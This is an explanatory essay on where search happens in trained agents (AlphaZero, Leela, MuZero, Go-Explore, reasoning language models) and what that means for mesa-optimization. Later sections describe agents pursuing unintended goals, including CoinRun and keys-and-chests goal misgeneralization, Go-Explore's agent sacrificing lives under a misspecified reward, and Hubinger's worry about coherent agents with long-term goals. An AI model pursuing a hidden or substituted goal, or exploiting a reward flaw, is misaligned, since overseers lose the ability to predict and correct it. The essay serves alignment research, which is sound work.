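DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Its network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the outcome of the game. The program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search:

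1. From the current position, it follows a line of moves, favouring those that the policy rates highly or that have turned out well so far, but also trying some that it has rarely visited.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value.
3. The program passes the value back along the line and updates its record of each move.
4. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has visited most often.

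Training adjusts the value output to match the result of the game, and the policy to match the share of visits that each move received. If π(a) is move a's share and p(a) is the policy's probability for it, the policy's loss is

−Σ π(a) log p(a)

Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice 10% and two quieter moves 60% and 30%. The search finds that the sacrifice wins, and spends 70% of its visits there and 20% and 10% on the others. The cross-entropy loss is then 1.83, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the policy matched the search exactly. Training therefore pushes the network to favour the sacrifice before any search is run. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the network learns little from a search that uses little compute and mostly repeats the policy's first preference.

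The network faces this pressure even if the search will always be available, because AlphaZero's training compares the network's own prediction with the search's answer. The network's mistakes count against it even when the search corrects them, so AlphaZero is a poor fit for the hard-coded optimization hypothesis. The hypothesis fits TreeQN better, because TreeQN uses tree search as part of computing its values and is trained on the result of that search. The built-in search can then make up for what the rest of the network lacks.

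### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one of its networks with the tree search switched off. That network had learned from the results of tree searches that used an earlier network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes similar training for a newer Leela network. In both cases, as with Go-Explore's finished networks, the search was over before the network learned from it.

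The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and each of the 64 squares has its own activations. Jenner and colleagues gave it 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version of Leela could not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, in which Leela makes the first move, the opponent replies, and Leela makes the third.

To test whether the network used information about the third move to choose the first, they made a small change to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into a run on the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move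 lands, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

An attention head in a late layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such connections, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe could also read the third move's square from the network with 92% accuracy. The same probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so it was not solving the puzzles itself.

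Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, but search requires considering more than one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it considers both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and much weaker traces of the seventh. But Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Leela's network reasons along several lines in parallel.

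Leela's network can find the right move in a middle layer and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have chosen at each layer. The network solved 23,601 puzzles, but in another 8,648 a middle layer had the solution and the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, but later layers had shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

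They also ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have been trained toward that move if these positions had come up in training. With enough search during play, the full program also finds the solutions. Leela therefore has look-ahead inside the network and a stronger search outside it, which still corrects some of the network's mistakes.

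The look-ahead found in Leela's network is evidence against the claim that search during training always removes the need for search in the network. It is weaker evidence that the search taught the network to look ahead. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward alone, without a tree search to imitate, so a steady supply of new positions may matter more than having a search to imitate. None of the Leela studies compares the network with an identical one trained on, say, human moves, a comparison that would show how much of the look-ahead comes from imitating a search.

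### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program that searches. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Their largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

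This player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain the result. The ratings below come from a separate tournament between programs.

| Player | Searches during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
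| AlphaZero, policy network alone | No | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network alone | No | 2292 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 |

By the usual rating formula, Leela with search would take about 96% of the points against its own policy network, and Stockfish would take about 91% against the network that learned from it. The networks acquired much of the searching engines' skill but still lack a good deal of it. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that more scale alone would necessarily close the gap.

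Without search, the network sometimes draws a game it was winning. In completely winning positions, several moves have predicted values close to 100%. Because the network has no record of its earlier moves, it may head for checkmate in three moves on one turn and then switch to a different plan on the next. As a workaround, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them were above 99%, so the player used some search to finish off games.

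The network's strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues think it may have learned to look ahead, because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. That would fit Hubinger and colleagues' expectation about chess. Among smaller networks with the same number of weights, one with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles and one with two layers solved 54.7%. More layers leave room for step-by-step calculation, but they also help with many other things.

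### When MuZero's planning helps

MuZero extends AlphaZero's search to games whose rules it isn't given. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero learns to predict only what it needs for planning, such as the policy at each imagined step, and searches through those predictions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues removed parts of this search to see when it helped. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, a small version of Go and three tasks with simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the untrained network's score and 100% is the full system's score.

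| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and during test games | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training, when search gave the network better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. Removing search after training lowered performance by about ten points. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pole, and both benefited strongly from search during the test. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

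These results resemble Go-Explore's division of labour, in which search improves training and the network then acts alone. They don't show whether the network learned to plan or only to react well, because Hamrick and colleagues measured scores and did not examine its activations. They did find that agents trained on a few mazes in a small version of Pac-Man improved only slightly in new mazes when they searched more, even with a perfect simulator. The policy and value estimates that guided the search had not generalized well enough. This kind of search also needs some reward to guide it, which may be why MuZero scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

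### Finished routes and whole learning histories

Whether search during training teaches the network to search depends largely on what the network has to reproduce. Suppose Go-Explore reloads a saved state on a ledge 100 times and takes random actions from it, and 99 attempts end in a fire pit while one reaches a rope. Only the successful attempt is passed on to robustification, the phase that trains the network, so the network never has to use the 99 failures to work out what to try next.

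Chess training also discards the failed lines. The network learns how often the search visited each move but never receives the search tree. However, chess keeps producing new positions, and the board shows everything needed to work out a move. In Montezuma's Revenge, looking ahead would not be enough even if the temple changed from game to game, because the network would also have to learn to explore rooms it couldn't see.

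A record of failures is useful for that. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on thousands of tasks and saved each agent's entire learning history, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict each next action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. Because the recorded agents keep improving, the transformer can predict their actions well only by learning how past results lead to better choices.

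In one task, an agent in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to place them, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000. The transformer played a series of episodes in each new room and became nearly optimal by using what had happened in earlier episodes. Its weights were fixed, so all of this learning took place in its activations.

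Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on expert play alone, the closest counterpart to Go-Explore's finished routes. This network failed to explore in most of the tasks. An expert who knows where the key is walks straight to it, so a network that copies the expert learns nothing about finding a key in an unknown place.

It would be hard to do the same with Go-Explore's own history. Much of it consists of reloading saved states, which a player can't do, so researchers would need the version in which a network plays its way back to those states. They would also need many different temples, because a network could still memorize the route through a single one. The transformer would also need a much longer context. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal way of exploring, which is at most 200 steps in the dark rooms but would be 200,000 to 400,000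 steps in full-length games of Montezuma's Revenge.

Even with suitable data, the ability may not last. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that learning from context can fade as training continues, leaving the network to rely on what its weights already store.

### Learning to explore across many tasks

A network can also learn to explore through reward, without a history to copy, if it trains on many tasks and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that this can fail when the reward is the obvious one, the total score over several episodes in the same task. Early in training, the agent can't yet use what it discovers, so exploring only lowers its score. It learns to stop exploring, and then never learns to use discoveries.

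First-Explore trains two policies that share most of their weights. The exploit policy is trained to score as much as possible in the current episode, given a record of earlier exploration. Training favours the explore policy's episodes when the exploit policy scores higher afterwards, regardless of the explore policy's own score. After training, the researchers test how many exploration episodes to allow before switching to the exploit policy.

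In one test, every new maze has three visible locations that each give a reward of +1 or −1. Each has a 30% chance of giving +1, so visiting an unknown one loses 0.4 points on average, but a good one is worth returning to. First-Explore averaged 0.47 points, and perfect play would average at most 0.64. Two of the three agents trained on total reward averaged exactly 0 because they had learned to spin on the spot, much as standard algorithms learn to stand still in Pitfall.

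The explore policy learned to give up points to gain information, which Go-Explore's training never requires of its network. But it doesn't decide when it has explored enough, because the researchers fix how much it explores.

DeepMind's AdA (2023) applied this kind of training on a larger scale, with a curriculum that matched task difficulty to the agent's ability. Norman and Clune write that AdA could adapt about as a human would to complex tasks it had not trained on. They add that it always maximized its score in the current episode, so it might have trouble when exploring first means giving up points.

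### Trying and abandoning options in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reasoning can look like a search. For example, a model may try one way of factoring an equation, find that it doesn't work, and go back to try another.

Sandmann and colleagues describe training these models as a search over possible chains of reasoning, with the successful chains distilled back into the model. Like Go-Explore, this training reinforces the attempts that worked. But a successful chain of reasoning can include wrong turns, and a reward for the final answer also reinforces the sentences in which the model gives up on one idea and starts another. Go-Explore's archive replaces such detours with shorter routes. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning could therefore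 teach a model to search, which robustification does not.

Whether search during training teaches the network to search is disputed. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) offers two hypotheses, one of which is that training leads the model to internalize a search algorithm. Stream of Search does this deliberately by training models on written records of searches, much as algorithm distillation trains them on learning histories. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, proves that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to search a hidden tree without examples of when to turn back, though this doesn't mean that today's language models learned to search this way.

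The other hypothesis is that the base model already had these abilities from its earlier training on text, and reinforcement learning only makes it use them more often. The main evidence is a 2025 comparison by Yue and colleagues, cited in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. The comparison uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Given enough attempts, base models matched or beat their trained versions. For example, a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Training that raises 5% to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already produce the solution.

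This is reasonable evidence about which answers a base model can reach, but weaker evidence about search. A model can reach the right answer in one of 100 attempts without ever reconsidering, and whoever runs the attempts and picks out the correct one is doing some of the searching.

Some models revise their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states and tracked which multiple-choice answer they favored at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% by chance. The models seem to be correcting a superficial first guess, but the figures don't show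 which stage of training produced this behavior.

The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts would almost always fail. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate of each step to 95%, the model would solve the problem in 36% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, just as a few seconds of random play can get past each obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge, but it would almost never get all 20 right in one attempt.

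## What the location of search means for mesa-optimization

Mesa-optimizers worry safety researchers because nobody writes down their objectives. If a program outside the network does the search, people can read its criterion before relying on the system. The location of the search also affects what goes wrong when the environment changes.

### Where the objective sits

| | Search outside the network | Search inside the network | Search in both |
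|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Go-Explore with saved states | The Sokoban network | Policy-based Go-Explore |
| Location of the objective | The program's formulas and the game's score | The network's weights and activations | Destinations in the archive, ways of reaching them in the network |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | Only by inferring it from experiments | The destination, but not the means |
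| When the environment changes | The network repeats old responses until someone reruns the search | The network may find new ways to pursue its objective, right or wrong | Stored routes may no longer work, and the network may be unable to follow new ones |

Go-Explore's search follows written rules that anyone can read and change, such as the weight W for choosing cells and the preference for higher-scoring and shorter routes. People can also check the routes it finds by replaying them, because each route is a list of button presses.

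However, these rules govern the search and aren't part of the finished network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training is over. The formula for W therefore doesn't predict what a robustified network will do if the key moves to another platform. If the network only reacts, Joe will probably jump to where the key used to be. Someone would then have to run the search again in the altered temple and train the network on the new routes.

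A network that searches might get the moved key without retraining, but its search would follow its own mesa-objective, which training may not have fully determined. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects instead. The same could happen with keys and points in Montezuma's Revenge.

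A network's reward predictions can be a misleading guide to its objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with a new layout in every level. In their version, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Like Go-Explore's networks, the agents' networks had one output for actions and another for expected reward. The expected reward was highest near the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so anyone inferring the agent's objective from it would have expected the agent to stop there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

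In policy-based Go-Explore, people can read the first half of the objective, which is where the agent should go. The algorithm chooses target cells from the archive using the weight W = 1/(0.5 × C_steps + 1), where C_steps is the number of steps that agents have spent in a cell. A cell with two steps has half the weight of an untouched one, and a cell with 198 steps has a hundredth. People can also read the target cell given to the network, but not how the network will get there.

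The search and the objective can also be in different parts of the system. MuZero's tree search is ordinary code, but the values it compares come from a trained network, so a person can follow every step of the search without knowing why one move scores higher than another. Hubinger and colleagues see a safety advantage in built-in search, but they add that a trained model of the objective could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training. NGU's novelty reward has a similar weakness. Its formula is explicit, but the distances in it come from an embedding network, so that network determines what counts as new.

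### From a long task to an inner planner

A network can solve a long task with rare rewards without containing a planner. Random play would almost never find the reward, so something must have searched for a route, but the network that performs the route need not have found it. Go-Explore found routes using an archive and random button presses, and in Salimans and Chen's method a person found them. The network then only had to learn to perform the routes reliably.

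Agent57 is a harder case because its trained policies do the exploring, without being given a route in advance. But they explored over billions of frames while training kept updating the weights. Once those updates have reinforced the actions that led to treasure, the finished network can repeat them without comparing alternatives.

How strongly a win suggests that a network plans depends on how often a purely reactive network would also win. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a network plans, and that a planner would beat the game 90% of the time. If a reactive network trained on known routes would win 80% of the time, a win raises the chance that the network plans to only about 11%. If instead the temple changes in every game, nobody supplies a route, and a reactive network would win 1% of the time, a win raises that chance to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why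 the same reasoning could be poor for Go-Explore and good for some other system.

Some recent accounts of mesa-optimization make this mistake easy. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists three pressures that it expects to make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. One is that tasks requiring planning or strategic reasoning inherently benefit from internal search. Montezuma's Revenge requires planning in some sense, but the planning can be finished before the network begins to learn. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) more carefully says that searching can be better than memorizing when a model has to give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs, a condition that a long task doesn't necessarily meet.

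### From two games to all sparse rewards

Sparse rewards may still sometimes produce a planner inside the network. Nobody appears to have probed the networks that beat these two games, so even they may plan.

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall also combine rare rewards with a fixed layout, and in Go-Explore the network learns from finished routes. Both features reduce the need for an inner planner, but rewards can be sparse without them. If a game had equally rare rewards, a layout that changed each time, and no archive, a network that learned to win it would benefit much more from doing its own search. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about a single long maze suggests that even a fixed layout could produce a general route-finder if training favoured short descriptions strongly enough.

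Rare rewards may also affect which objective a network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when the substitutes are easier to learn, for example because they bring more frequent feedback. If the real reward comes once in several hundred actions, an event that happens every few seconds along the way is easier to learn as a goal. A network could learn such a substitute whether or not it searches.

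### Sacrificing lives

The network in policy-based Go-Explore sacrificed lives to save time. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the game has no penalty for losing a life, but an emulator bug kept the game's character, Joe, out of the next level if he reached the treasure room on his last life.

Ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain the habit. Suppose Joe is deep inside a room and the next target is back near its entrance. Walking back takes 70 steps, while dying puts him there in 20. With the discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 1 for reaching the target is worth 0.49 if he walks and 0.82 if he dies. The bug may not matter until 500 steps later, when a reward of 1 is worth less than 0.01. Training would therefore favour dying, even if the network had never considered the rest of the level.

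The archive probably made this worse. Its cells for Montezuma's Revenge record Joe's position, room, level and keys, but not how many lives he has left. When two routes reach the same cell with the same score, the archive therefore keeps the shorter one, even if it leaves Joe on his last life.

This is closer to a badly specified reward than to a hidden objective. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by the score. With a badly specified reward, an agent does something unintended that scores well. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills when conditions change but scores badly because it pursues a different goal. Joe's deaths helped him reach nearby targets, and conditions did not change, because the bug was there throughout training. The agent did lose points it could have earned in later levels, but the discount factor gave those points little weight, so training put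 little pressure on the agent to change.

The problem was also easy to fix because the rules that made dying worthwhile were outside the network, so Ecoffet and colleagues could end every episode at the first death without finding out how the network represented death.

### Keys and chests

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to what people fear from a mesa-optimizer. The agent moves through randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could almost always use a key it picked up, and collecting every key was an excellent strategy. In the test the researchers reversed the ratio.

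The agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. That looks more like a response to pictures of keys than like a plan, because a planner that understood the game would know it already had them.

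The network had no memory between steps. That doesn't rule out search, since Leela's network looks ahead within a single pass. But a learned habit of heading for keys explains the result just as well, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The failure requires only that the agent's skills carry over to the new mazes and that the wrong goal works as well as the right one during training.

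Whether a test exposes that failure depends on the levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests, so it scores about the same as an agent that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use. Adding a few informative levels to training also helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going to the coin.

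Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization requires varied training, because otherwise agents tend to memorize actions that stop working when anything changes. A network that has only played Montezuma's Revenge is therefore more likely to play an altered version of the game badly than to pursue the wrong goal competently. Training it on many versions would make it more capable, but could also lead it to pursue a wrong goal competently.

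### Harm without search

Barnett (2020) argues in *Malign generalization without internal search* that a system can generalize harmfully even if it never searches. Barnett's example is a lunar lander trained only on red landing pads. It learns a short list of rules: if red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if red ground is to the right, do the reverse; and if red ground is directly below, run both at 35%. If the real pad is blue and a crater is red, the lander correctly identifies the red ground and flies competently to the crater without comparing any plans.

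Barnett thinks that much more capable systems could have the same structure. Their rules could call complicated subroutines, such as one that searches for the fastest route to Paris. That search might work perfectly even if the rule that set Paris as the destination was mistaken. A safety check that looked for a single objective inside a search could then miss the problem.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", replied in the comments that this is still optimization, with an objective that changes according to the situation. Hubinger thought such an objective could be easy to interpret if it were a short list of conditions, but difficult if the conditions depended on the agent's optimization. Hubinger also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a system needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk.

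Barnett's lander shows that harm doesn't require search, but search can make a wrong goal harder to contain. If a ridge stands between the lander and the red crater, the lander may fly into it by following its three rules. A lander that searches for ways to reach red ground would go round. Similarly, blocking a passage might stop a reactive network that collects useless keys, but only delay one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in changed environments generally, because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective.

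### Whether the definition still fits

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a mesa-optimizer should require explicit search. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) drops this requirement and defines goal misgeneralization without assumptions about a network's internal structure. Some commenters on *Is the term mesa-optimizer too narrow?* proposed that a network should count as having a goal if that is a good way to describe it, even if it does no internal search.

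This makes the keys-and-chests agent easy to describe, but it needs a limit, because a bottle cap also behaves as if its goal were to keep water in. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how likely the path would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that kept going to the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a path and moved randomly once its starting point changed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how likely each possible goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

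Another objection is that training may not favour inner search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses memory and computation that a network with limited computing power could have used for a better policy. The post grants that training may still select for goal-directed behaviour. The objection seems right for a network with a few layers and one fixed game, but it is less convincing in general, because reinforcement learning produced a planner in Sokoban.

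In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) doubt that language models behave like optimizers unless developers work hard to make them do so. They asked models the same questions many times and divided the errors into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal should show mostly bias. In the models they tested, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

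They also trained networks to imitate an optimizer, which they describe as an attempt to build a mesa-optimizer deliberately. Each network learned to predict the optimizer's next step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, then had to continue from its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The networks seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than how to keep aiming for it over many steps.

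The results of Hägele and colleagues are good evidence against assuming that every failure of a capable model comes from a coherent hidden goal. They are weaker evidence about whether such goals can arise. Training can produce very rare kinds of systems, such as networks that beat Montezuma's Revenge, so it might also produce optimizers even if, as Hägele and colleagues argue, these make up a vanishingly small share of possible systems of the same kind. The language models they tested are also well behind today's best. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, so errors on the tasks those models found hard may also become more consistent as better models find the tasks easier.

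Other researchers explain trained models without mentioning search. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which patterns inside a model lead to behaviour that training reinforces. Such a pattern can be as simple as "if there is trash in view, grab it" or as broad as seeking reward, and they leave open what mechanism produces it. They expect collections of narrow habits to do worse than broader motivations in new situations, but note that a few habits could be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward. Their argument for broader motivations resembles the case for planners in varied environments, but it doesn't require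 anything to search.

Hubinger's own use of "inner alignment" has also widened. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes it as ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways, with no mention of search. But Hubinger still worries most about models trained on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because they might become coherent agents that optimize for long-term goals. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this scenario a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in November 2025 wrote that it had hardly been encountered yet. Like a game of Montezuma's Revenge, running a company is a long task, but it involves new situations that no stored route covers.

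The narrower definition remains useful because behaviour in training may not reveal what a model will do later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Researchers who know that the Sokoban network searches can predict that it will look for a detour when its route is blocked. Calling the keys-and-chests agent a mesa-optimizer would imply a similar prediction, but nobody has tested it. The term "goal misgeneralization" describes what that agent did without implying anything about how it chose its path.
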